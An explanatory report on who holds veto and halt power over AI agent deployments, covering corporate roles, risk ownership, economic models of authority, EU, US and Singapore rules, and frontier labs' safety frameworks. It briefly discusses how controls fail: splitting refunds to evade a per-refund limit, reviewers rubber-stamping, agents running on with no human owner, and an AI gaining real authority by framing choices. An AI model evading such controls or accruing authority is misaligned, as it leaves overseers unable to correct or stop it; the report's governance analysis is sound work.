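# Who can veto the deployment of AI agents inside organizations

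## What a veto over deploying an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take several steps without a person directing each one. Organizations use agents to answer customers, write code, sort IT requests and draft documents. An agent needs access to real data, accounts or systems to do this work, and deploying it means giving it that access, whether it will deal with customers or only with staff. A veto is the power to block a deployment that others in the organization want, or to set conditions on it.

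An organization chart often doesn't show who holds this power, because the person blamed when an agent fails, the person who may refuse it beforehand and the person able to switch it off can be three different people. In a 2026 IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, according to The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*. IBM sells tools for controlling AI, so the figure deserves some caution. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split across the AI industry, in which companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can inspect and warn, governments can regulate within their borders, and no structure connects the three.

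### Refusing, stopping and answering for the loss

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is. But it distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. Someone with a veto can limit either one and let the rest of the deployment go ahead.

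Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, decided separately for each type of internal IT request what its agent could do. Staff scored each type by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resets passwords alone. It can diagnose a failed connection between two systems, but an engineer must sign off before it repairs anything. It does not handle security changes.

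Halt power is the authority and technical means to stop an agent that is already running. Whoever holds the veto need not also hold halt power, although a template charter in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives both to a single governance function. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of control needed to stop a system. Technical control is whether anyone can stop it, and institutional control is whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop.

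The risk owner is the person who answers for the financial losses if a deployment goes wrong. IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces the international standard definition, which is someone with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. In a given company, the accountable person may not have that authority, so it is safer to define the role by accountability alone. Packt's *Risk Ownership and Accountability*, a chapter from a training book for security managers, advises giving each risk to one senior person, on the ground that giving it to a department leaves it without an owner.

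A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a risk owner to go ahead despite a known risk. The US government has a formal version of the risk owner's role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *authorizing official* describes an official with authority to assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. In companies, someone from the business side normally signs the acceptance. Open Exam Prep's *Risk and Control Ownership* teaches that security managers advise on business risk but do not accept it on the business's behalf. It is an anonymous study guide and a weak source except as a sign of what security managers learn.

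Formal authority is the right to decide, which rules and job descriptions confer. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds that right. The terms come from Aghion and Tirole's economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which models how a superior with too little information ends up rubber-stamping a subordinate's proposal.

### The roles and the three lines

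The board of directors sets how much risk the organization will take and appoints the chief executive, who runs it. Business unit heads run particular activities, such as lending or customer service, and are usually the people who want the agent. The chief information officer (CIO) is responsible for information technology, and the chief information security officer (CISO) for information security. Some organizations also have a chief risk officer, who looks after the system for managing risks of every kind. This officer can have less power than the title suggests. Under *RMG 211*, the Australian Department of Finance's guidance for public bodies, the chief risk officer advises, while ultimate responsibility stays with the head of the body or its governing board. Developers rank lowest of these people, but they build or configure the agent, write its instructions and connect its tools.

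The best-known scheme for dividing such duties is the three lines model. According to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a history of the model by the risk software company Protecht, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used a version of it, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) spread it internationally from 2013. The IIA published a new edition on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), which left the core unchanged. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the three lines. Management, the first line, owns risks and runs the controls on them. Risk specialists, the second line, advise, monitor and challenge. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board independent assurance and makes no management decisions.

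Protecht says the first line makes decisions and the second improves their quality. Taken strictly, the model gives a CISO or chief risk officer in the second line no veto unless the organization deliberately adds one. The model is also hard to apply to technology staff. An older guide, the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Governance of risk*, lists IT among the second-line control departments, but an IT department that builds and runs an agent is doing first-line work, so it would be challenging its own decisions.

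### A refund agent, from budget to daily use

Suppose a retailer's head of customer service wants an agent that reads complaints, checks orders and issues refunds. Seven things have to happen before the agent becomes part of daily work, and somebody can say no at each of them.

**Budget.** The finance director can decline to pay for an agent, but will mostly ask whether it saves more than it costs. The head of customer service can avoid this veto by staying under her own spending limit, or by waiting, because the help-desk software the retailer already uses may gain a refund agent in its next update. IMDA reports that the drugmaker MSD has a standing rule that agents inside a vendor's software may by default act only within that vendor's own system. Such a rule applies even when nobody notices the update.

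The purchasing department can hold back a contract until the supplier explains how it handles customer data and what it guarantees. IMDA recommends settling these points in the contract and, where gaps remain, reconsidering whether the deployment is within the organization's risk tolerance. But if a developer builds the agent on the retailer's existing account with a model company, the department has no new purchase to hold back.

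In a security review, the retailer's own rules determine whether the CISO has a veto. The CISO has one if the rules require their signature before anything goes live. If the CISO only assesses the risk, the head of customer service can sign a risk acceptance and go ahead with the agent even when the CISO's report recommends against it. She can also bring the project to the CISO only a week before the launch date she has promised the chief executive.

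Or the CISO might agree on the condition that a person approves any refund above $50. Madhuri Chandoor, founder of the security company PromptHalo, told The Next Web how a customer could get around this by asking for ten refunds of $50 instead of one of $500. Chandoor sells a product that looks for such patterns, but her example doesn't depend on it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the violations organizations care about depend on sequences of actions. Checking refunds one at a time will miss these violations, so the CISO needs a limit on the total refunded per customer or per day.

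**Legal review.** The lawyers can refuse an agent on grounds of consumer law or privacy, but they work from a description. For example, they might approve an agent that will propose refunds, with an employee approving each one. Two months later, the employee is approving 400 proposals a day and spending three seconds on each. Nobody has bypassed the lawyers, but the retailer is now running an agent they might well have refused. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because a low rate or very quick answers may mean the reviewers have stopped reading.

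**Credentials.** The agent cannot move money without an account on the payment system. An administrator on the CIO's staff issues that account, and may be the most junior person in this example with an effective veto. A customer service manager could get around the veto by lending the agent her own login. IMDA's rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they hold themselves would not prevent this, because she gives the agent exactly the permissions she has. Following IMDA's advice that every agent have its own identity would prevent it. If the agent uses her login, the payment records will list its refunds under her name, and the retailer may struggle to tell which ones she made herself. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of agents.

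Issuing credentials can also be a deliberate control. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company among IMDA's cases, the human resources director issues a new credential to the payroll agent before each monthly run, and so can refuse each month. The credential limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

**Release.** *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for putting agents into use, lists three conditions for deployment: evidence that the technology can support the task, permission under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition does not establish the others. At the retailer, a developer could easily switch the agent on because the tests went well and the lawyers agreed, even though no one had decided that the possible losses were worth it. NIST's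 playbook page *Manage* calls for an explicit determination of whether deployment should proceed. Even with one, the chief executive could approve a trial on 1% of customers, which is sensible practice, and the share could then rise gradually to 100% without a second decision.

A veto over an agent in daily operation can fail even when nobody defies it. Suppose an agent begins refunding orders that customers never placed on a Saturday night. The engineer on call can cancel its credentials in a minute but doubts that she has the authority to shut down refunds for the whole company. The head of customer service has that authority but doesn't know how to shut them down. If each waits for the other, the refunds continue. Under NIST's framework, as quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, organizations should assign responsibility for deactivating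 AI systems and make sure that people understand it.

Few organizations seem to have practised stopping an AI system. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, 12% of respondents said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Most (56%) did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

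The head of customer service may also change jobs. The agent will keep issuing the refunds that person wanted because, as the same paper observes, an agent stores an instruction but not its purpose. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a related fear among practitioners, that agents will set themselves task after task with no clear human owner to stop them.

### Why approval does not last

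Ordinary software also changes after approval, and employees have long installed programs that nobody cleared, but agents make both problems worse. The retailer approved a combination of a model, instructions, tools and permissions, and different people can alter each of them. The supplier might replace the model, a manager might rewrite "refund faulty goods" as "keep customers happy", and a developer might connect the agent to the loyalty-points system so that it can offer points as well as cash. Any of these changes may affect what the agent does more than the original purchase did, and none automatically sends the project back to the CISO or the lawyers.

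IMDA's answer is to define in advance which changes trigger a new review. At PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, the team that built the report-drafting agent, rather than its users, watches for changes in the underlying model. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) goes further and treats control over an agent's design as a separate form of authority that existing controls do not cover. It recommends independent oversight of that authority, for instance by internal audit or a board risk committee, so that it does not rest wholly with the technology leaders who design and deploy the agents. At the retailer, this would mean that someone outside the CIO's department checks who can edit the refund instructions.

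Employees can also start an agent without buying anything. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, launched with limited security controls, and IMDA advises against installing it on work devices that hold sensitive data. An employee who installs it anyway creates shadow AI, meaning AI tools or agents used at work without the knowledge or approval of the people responsible for approving them. Most of the refusals in the refund example are possible only if someone submits a request. The main exception is the administrator's control over credentials, which an employee can get around with a borrowed login.

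### What each kind of evidence can show

This retailer's written rules would show an outsider who has the formal authority to veto a deployment, but little else. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on organizational research which finds that a committee can exist without having any influence, and that people may routinely bypass a binding policy. Theory helps explain when this happens, for instance when a CISO gets far more requests than they have time to review, but it cannot show how common it is.

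Surveys cover many organizations at once, but they record what people believe about their own power. The CISO and the head of customer service might both sincerely claim the final say. Counts of refusals are also hard to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops may reflect either vigilant supervision or weak control earlier on, and they would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge. Observing unapproved use, for example through network records, can reveal agents that nobody had the chance to refuse, which neither surveys nor rules can do.

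Banks offer a longer record because their rules for testing and approving quantitative models call for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the independence, skill and influence to get a model changed. That record can show how a right to object works over time, though banks answer to supervisors who can punish them and most retailers do not. Outcome studies compare failures at organizations with and without gatekeepers, but the results are hard to interpret because the organizations that appoint gatekeepers are probably more careful and would have had fewer failures anyway.

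Case reports come closest to showing who has real authority, because they can establish who objected to a particular deployment, who overruled the objection and who finally stopped the agent. But they disproportionately cover disasters. If the retailer's CISO had rejected the refund agent and everyone had accepted that decision, there would have been no incident to investigate and probably no report.

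## Arguments about who should be able to say no

Much of the argument over AI agents repeats a long-running debate in economics about why anyone lets managers make decisions with other people's money. One especially useful paper explains why the person who proposes something shouldn't also approve it, and another explains why approvers often end up approving whatever they are sent.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

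*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) breaks a decision into four steps. Initiation is making proposals, ratification is choosing which ones go ahead, implementation is carrying those out, and monitoring is measuring how well the people in charge did and rewarding them accordingly. The paper calls initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

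Its main claim is that the people who manage a decision should not also control it whenever they bear little of its financial result. In a large company the shareholders bear that result, because they get whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. A bad project costs them far more than it costs the manager who proposed it. If that manager could also approve the project and judge its results, the shareholders would have very little protection. Auditors apply the same idea on a small scale when they recommend that the clerk who bills customers not also record their payments.

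At the retailer with the refund agent, the head of customer service proposes the agent and runs it, so somebody else should approve it and check how it does. The owner of a three-person shop could reasonably propose, approve, run and check the agent herself. Fama and Jensen make an exception for organizations in which a few people hold the detailed knowledge that decisions require and the same people bear the losses. The shop owner knows her customers and pays for every wrong refund. Even a small charity still needs a board, though, because its director is spending donors' money.

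The theory is less useful for choosing the second person. It describes a hierarchy in which senior managers ratify what junior managers propose, with a board of directors at the top. By this account, the retailer's chief executive could be the approver, and the approver need not be a security specialist. Fama and Jensen also expect large organizations to spread control among many people, since no single person knows enough to judge every proposal. This is a reason not to send every agent to one central committee. Their evidence is that corporations, large partnerships, mutual funds and universities all separate management from control and have all survived. Law or habit could produce the same pattern, and the paper doesn't compare how firms perform with and without the separation.

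### Why an uninformed reviewer says yes

Aghion and Tirole model an organization that has separated the two roles: a superior has the right to decide, and a subordinate looks for projects. (Economists call the subordinate an "agent", which would be confusing here.) Both have to spend effort to learn what the possible projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

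If the superior is informed about the projects, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favorite and she approves it, because his favorite benefits her on average, while a project she picked blindly could be a disaster. He therefore has real authority whenever only he is informed.

In one version of the model, the superior starts investigating only when a proposal reaches her, as a security reviewer would. Before subtracting the cost of her investigation, the organization can then expect

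e × [E + (1 − E) × α] × B

where B is the value of her preferred project and α is the fraction of B she can expect from his.

A reviewer who can properly examine only 30 of the 200 AI agents that staff propose each month has real authority over at most 15% of them, and less if some examinations miss important facts. She has only the formal right to decide on the other 170, because she isn't informed about them. If she approves them unread, the people who built them have made the decision, and if she leaves them waiting, the backlog passes 2,000 within a year.

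She can do better by choosing which 30 to read. If a one-page form is enough to pick out the agents that could do serious damage, the 15% she reads might cover most of the possible losses. She could also ask an AI system to summarize all 200 and recommend refusals, but then the real decision may pass to that system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this kind of arrangement and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

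Hiring more reviewers can also discourage initiative. In the model, subordinates put less effort into finding projects when they expect someone to overrule them. Suppose α is 0.6 and staff come up with a workable agent 90% of the time. If reviewers examine 15% of proposals, the firm gets 59% of B under the formula. Examining half of them would raise the value of an average proposal from 66% of B to 80%. But if the extra scrutiny meant that staff came up with a workable agent only 70% of the time, the firm would get 56%. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organization always overloads its superiors somewhat, because subordinates can then trust that their superiors will be too busy to interfere.

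That conclusion is hard to accept for AI agents because it assumes that the subordinate's favorite project is better for the superior than nothing, and an agent that can lose millions may be much worse than nothing. Aghion and Tirole address this possibility in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would lose money, an uninformed superior can refuse everything until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that his proposal isn't that one. Similarly, a CISO with no time to test 200 agents can demand test results from each team and veto any agent that arrives without them. This works only if checking the evidence takes much less work than producing it.

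By contrast, the sooner a project will lose its value, the less the superior investigates it and the more likely she is to approve it unexamined. A subordinate whose project she would dislike therefore has a reason to bring it to her late, as the head of customer service could do by going to the CISO a week before launch. Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors may come to treat lateness as a warning sign.

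A veto can also deprive the superior of information, because a subordinate who wants very different things tells her less if she can overrule him. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), by the economist Wouter Dessein, finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The case for a veto over AI agents therefore depends a lot on how far apart the interests of the people involved are.

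### What each person stands to gain and lose

Wallace (2026), who directs data and AI governance at Adobe, describes a typical conflict in *Nobody Is Incentivized to Do AI Governance (Yet)*. A product team wants to launch a feature that uses customer data in a questionable way. A review takes three weeks and delays the launch, so the product manager misses a target. Wallace writes that "Nobody got fired for the data decision", but somebody got a bad performance review for the delay.

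Suppose, for illustration, that deploying an agent brings in $1 million and, with probability p, also causes a loss of $5 million. The firm should deploy it if p is below 0.2, because the expected gain in millions, 1 − 5p, is then positive. But the manager who wants the agent and the security chief who reviews it each feel only part of the gain and loss, through bonuses, promotions and blame, and this can distort the decision.

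| | Share of the gain | Share of the loss | Accepts if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 100% ($1 million) | 100% ($5 million) | 0.2 |
| Manager | 10% ($100,000) | 2% ($100,000) | 1 |
| Security chief | 0.2% ($2,000) | 4% ($200,000) | 0.01 |

The manager accepts the agent at any probability of failure p below 1. At p = 0.4, the firm should expect to lose $1 million, but the manager still expects to gain $60,000. The security chief refuses at any p above 0.01, and so at p = 0.05 would turn down an agent from which the firm could expect to gain $750,000. Each person's limit is the firm's limit of 0.2 multiplied by their share of the gain and divided by their share of the loss. Anyone whose shares of the gain and the loss are equal, however small, would decide as the firm should.

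The manager also has no reason to find out what p is, since no answer would change the decision. If nobody else pays for testing, it probably won't happen.

The security chief's large share of the loss is plausible, since HFS Research argues that security chiefs often become scapegoats for breaches they couldn't have prevented. But their caution may not last. Check Point, a security company, says that people who slow down AI now also put their careers at risk. CIO.com's *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don't fully control* (2026) reports that 80% of the technology executives in the IBM survey said their chief executive had ordered them to speed up AI adoption. If refusing the agent would cost the security chief $20,000 in lost prospects, the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.11. At $38,000 it would match the firm's 0.2, and beyond that the security chief would start approving agents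 the firm ought to refuse. A security chief whose veto hasn't changed might therefore block nearly every agent one year and very few the next.

### An independent function with a hard stop

One response is to take the decision away from anyone with a revenue target. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, written by Adobe's head of AI and data governance, says that ethics officers and governance councils in most companies can flag a problem but cannot stop a product, and that the person who can stop it usually has a job that depends on shipping it. The article recommends that people with veto power not report to anyone who benefits from approval. Adobe gave every AI system a named owner and set up a steering committee that reports to its trust and security organization instead of its product teams.

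*Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk* reports that Lloyds Banking Group in Britain gives its model risk office, a second-line department, ultimate responsibility for the roll-out of AI. This departs from the usual three lines model, which leaves the risk with the first line.

A committee with a veto can hold up proposals for months. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, draws on interviews with 17 leaders at a financial firm given the pseudonym FinCo. FinCo's regional committees met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to review high-risk ones. A low-risk agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approved. Employees needed permission from both the lawyers and a committee even to use an internal chat tool that the firm had built for safe experiments. Frustrated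 teams went back to unapproved tools, and this shadow AI became more widespread than it had been before the committees existed.

A defender of the hard stop can fairly reply that FinCo's problem was making everyone queue, and that a veto over only the few most dangerous agents would have caused much less delay. FinCo is also a single firm. But independence doesn't solve the incentive problem. An independent security chief is protected from the manager but still gets no share of the gain, so may still refuse at p = 0.05. Letting the manager appeal to the chief executive would help, but it would make the veto less final.

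The best evidence for this position would be cases where an independent team stopped a launch that a senior manager wanted, the refusal stood, and similar agents failed elsewhere. The Adobe article doesn't describe any. Banks' reviews of their models and research on software approval boards are natural places to look. A rise in shadow AI after a company introduces a veto would count against the position.

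### The business owner decides and carries the risk

Many security professionals don't want the veto. ITWeb Brainstorm reports that Tom Scholtz of the research firm Gartner argues for "owner accountability", under which whoever owns a resource is responsible for protecting it, and the chief information security officer oversees risk decisions without making each one. Scholtz concedes that this adds some risk but thinks it is necessary for organizations to move faster.

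Spark's *CISOs DO Own the Risk* collects several versions of the argument from people in the industry. Duane Gran of Converge Technology Solutions points out that a company's lawyer doesn't own the risk of a lawsuit, and thinks security chiefs should answer for the quality of their advice. Peter Berlich, of a Swiss university, warns that when two people co-own a risk, neither may answer for it. *What an AI Risk Committee Can Do That a Manager Cannot* (2026), from the software company Kovrr, similarly complains that when a committee of nine makes a decision, no individual has taken responsibility for it.

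In the invented example, the business owner is the manager who says yes at any p. Supporters would reply that this manager doesn't yet carry enough of the risk. If the manager's share of the loss rose from 2% to 10%, the manager would say yes only up to p = 0.2, which is the limit the firm wants. Wallace suggests a mild version of this, which is to write responsibility for AI governance into job descriptions and performance reviews.

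It would be difficult to go much further, because ten percent of the loss is $500,000, more than most managers could pay, and the worst an employer can usually do is fire them. They may also have changed jobs by the time the agent fails. A company can partly get around this by requiring a more senior signature as the possible loss grows, much as the US government has an authorizing official accept the risk of running a system. This begins to resemble Fama and Jensen's hierarchy, in which one person proposes and a more senior one ratifies.

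The adviser's position is awkward too. Gabe Silva of the company Manasec, also quoted by Spark, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which security chiefs either never claimed the risk because they had no authority, or never got authority because they hadn't claimed the risk. People may also stop consulting an adviser who isn't accountable for anything.

This position would be easier to judge if we knew what happened to managers who signed a risk acceptance for a deployment that went wrong. If their careers did not suffer, they were not bearing the risk. Kovrr also recommends counting how often a deployment goes ahead over an objection. A low count could mean that owners listen to advice or that advisers have given up objecting. Aghion and Tirole raise the same problem with counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, since people don't make proposals they expect to be rejected.

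### Developers decide within enforced limits

In Netskope's *Architects of yes* (2026), James Robinson, the security company's CISO, writes, "The no is a confession, not a control." He means that a security chief who has to block an agent has usually failed to build the controls that would have made it safe to approve. Netskope sells such controls, but the argument also has support from people who don't. In *How to Make AI Governance Effective Long Before a Review*, Wallace (2026) objects to treating governance as a checkpoint after a team has built something.

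On this view, developers should be free to deploy whatever they like within limits that software enforces. A healthcare organization studied by van der Meulen and colleagues routes all traffic to its language models through an intermediate service, which logs every interaction and filters out policy violations. A heavily regulated organization in the same research sorts projects into three tiers by risk. Teams with low-risk projects go ahead on their own using approved tools, medium-risk projects run on platforms with built-in controls, and only high-risk projects go to a committee.

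Kovrr gives the clearest reason for preferring a standing prohibition to a veto. A veto affects only the cases that reach the meeting, while a prohibition applies to every deployment all the time, if a technical mechanism enforces it. For the reviewer with 200 proposals, a rule that no agent may send customer records to an outside model would cover all 200, if they all run on systems where the rule applies.

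But someone has to think of each rule first. A $50 limit on refunds did not stop ten refunds of $50. And if developers can edit the limits, they are approving their own work. A sensible answer is to have a separate team own the limits and revise them after each surprise. The regulated organization also rechecks whether the risk of earlier projects has changed. Relying on limits moves the veto from individual agents to the rules that govern them. That seems to be an improvement when most agents are alike, but weak protection against an agent that does something new.

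According to *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control*, organizations in the IBM survey that built governance into their AI systems reported 25% fewer incidents than those relying mainly on manual oversight. The figure is only weak support, because IBM has a commercial interest and organizations able to build such controls may be better run in other ways. An in-depth human review of a random sample of agents that passed the automatic checks would be more informative. If the reviewers would have refused many of them, the limits are too loose. Frequent exceptions for important projects would also count against the position, because the limits would then bind only people without influence.

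### Knowing what is running and being able to stop it

The companies in the IBM survey expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027. A reviewer who can examine 30 a month would need more than four and a half years to review them all once, and many would have changed by then. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, concludes in the same CIO.com article that "visibility now matters more than authority". Gogia would not require technology leaders to approve each agent, as long as they know which ones are active, which systems each can access and how to shut them down.

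Aghion and Tirole model this as contingent delegation. The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior can look at the results later and stop the project at some loss to herself. She stops it only when she would gain more than she would lose, so smaller harms continue. The power to halt is therefore worth less when stopping causes a larger loss. If the retailer has let go of the staff who used to handle complaints, switching off the refund agent leaves customers without an answer, so the retailer may tolerate many wrong refunds before doing so.

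How much a firm saves by stopping an agent depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a quick stop would halve the $5 million loss in the earlier example without reducing the gain. The firm could then accept the agent at any p below 0.4. If the loss came from leaked customer data, stopping the agent afterwards would recover very little, and the limit would stay near 0.2. In the IBM survey, 37% of high-severity agent incidents led to data exposure or security breaches. Speed also matters. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that an AI system at a bank can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees a pattern, and argues that the authority to shut it off must exist before the incident.

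Many companies can't yet do what this position requires. In a 2026 survey by the security company Kiteworks, cited by TechInformed, 56% to 59% of organizations had ways to watch their agents, such as monitoring and human review, but only 37% to 40% had ways to contain them, such as kill switches. Six in ten could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent. MIT Sloan Management Review argues that seeing what agents do is of little use without the authority to act on it.

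Gogia could answer that knowing how to stop an agent was always part of the proposal, and that these figures show companies have done only the easier part. That is fair, but a company that gives up prior approval before it can reliably stop its agents will have neither protection. Prior approval still looks necessary for agents whose mistakes are irreversible, even after the company can reliably stop them.

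Incident logs could test this better than surveys can. If most of the loss in typical incidents occurs after somebody notices the problem but before the agent stops, stopping it faster would prevent much of the loss. If most of it occurs before anyone notices, a kill switch won't help much, and the case for prior approval or tighter limits is stronger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) leaves open another question that matters here, which is how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. If the number is small, a company with 1,661 agents will have too few people to watch them, as it had too few to approve them.

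## What laws, standards and AI companies' rules say

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, decline to use it in a particular case, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too readily.

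Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If an organization has reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the regulator.

Both articles concern the power to halt a running system and do little to create a veto. An overseer can interrupt the system, but neither article gives her a say in whether the organization deploys it. The duty to suspend falls on the organization as a whole, which may leave that decision to its chief executive. The Act also doesn't define how much authority an overseer needs, so a company could give a junior employee the stop button, train him, and then reprimand him for using it.

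The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of education and policing. The list probably doesn't cover the retailer's refund agent, but it would cover an agent that ranks the retailer's job applicants.

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2027 date covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act does not require a European company that lets an agent rank job applicants to give anyone the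 authority to overrule the agent.

### An official who can refuse

US federal agencies already have an official with a nearly full veto over information systems. Under the Risk Management Framework that NIST revised in 2018, staff prepare a file on each system before it goes live. The file contains the security plan, an assessor's report on whether the protections work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The authorizing official reads the file and grants an authorization to operate, possibly with conditions, or denies one. If the official denies authorization, the system stays off, and if it is already running, the agency must halt it. The official can delegate the preparation but must make the decision personally.

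This framework gives one official the power to veto a system, the power to halt it and the responsibility for accepting its risk. The retailer had no such arrangement. White House policy requires agencies to authorize their systems, while private companies can choose whether to adopt the framework. But the authorizing official is usually the person who pays for the system or runs the activity it serves, so the arrangement looks more like a decision by the business owner than an independent veto. The official also authorizes whole systems, so an agent added as a feature to already authorized software gets a new decision only if someone judges the change significant enough.

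The current White House memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21 of April 2025, adds rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its likely effects and arrange human oversight, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements. The power the memorandum gives each agency's chief AI officer personally is mostly to allow exceptions. The officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by giving written reasons, and the agency must report the waiver to the White House budget office.

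Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt from the requirements if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. This is reasonable for a real trial, as long as the officer keeps checking that the pilot is still small.

New York's cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, binds banks, insurers and other firms that the state's Department of Financial Services licenses. Each needs a chief information security officer (CISO), who must report in writing to the board or its equivalent at least once a year. The regulation gives the CISO a few narrow vetoes but no general right to refuse new technology. For example, a firm that finds it infeasible to encrypt stored customer data can rely on another protection only if the CISO approves it in writing. A CISO could use this to block an agent that needs an unencrypted copy of the customer database. The regulation would not help the CISO block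 an agent that encrypts everything but has too much freedom to move money.

The CISO and the highest-ranking executive must also both sign the firm's annual statement to the regulator on whether it complied. A CISO who refuses to sign puts the chief executive in an awkward position, so the signing requirement may give the CISO more influence over an agent than any of the specific approvals. But the firm files the statement only once a year, possibly long after the agent went live.

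Singapore's framework for agents is guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January 22 announcement, describes recommendations to organizations and makes them responsible for deployment. According to Mondaq's summary, the part on accountability calls for clearly allocated responsibilities and approval checkpoints. An organization can follow both recommendations and still let the head of customer service approve her own agent.

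Still, the Singapore document deals with problems that the binding rules mostly miss, such as agents inside a vendor's software and reviewers who have stopped reading what they approve. The AI Act was written for high-risk products, the NIST framework for government computer systems, the White House memorandum for AI-assisted decisions and Part 500 for financial firms' security, though all four cover some AI agents. Rules designed for agents are currently voluntary for companies.

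### Who decides at the companies that make the models

An AI company's own staff may use a new model for weeks or months before any customer can. The company's rules therefore have to cover both whether to release the model and whether to use it inside the company, where it may have access to source code and the machines that train later models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's procedure for the most severe risks. Anthropic (2026) publishes a record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.3 in May 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

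| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the report on a model's risks | Staff who write the case that a model is safe |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy before its 2026 rewrite | A corporate review body, such as a safety council |
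| Who can reverse it | The board, by an explicit rule | The board, through its ordinary powers | Google's senior management, through its ordinary powers |
| Who hears about it | The board's safety committee | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through regular briefings | Governments, in some serious cases |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads a report on what a model can do and, if the model is sufficiently dangerous, another on its safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, more tests, or better safeguards. The chief executive or a designated person then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The group has no right to delay a launch, because under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework it "does not have the ability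 to 'filibuster'".

In Fama and Jensen's terms, this hardly separates ratification from management. A chief executive who has promised investors a March launch also decides whether the launch is too risky. The group may still have considerable real authority, because its members have studied the evidence and the chief executive may not have. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. But these powers depend on leadership wanting to hear from the group, and members who object too often may not be reappointed.

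OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little because the sections on safeguards don't state how confident it must be that they work. A member of the advisory group who wants to refuse a deployment because they are only 80% sure that a safeguard will hold therefore can't cite a requirement for greater confidence.

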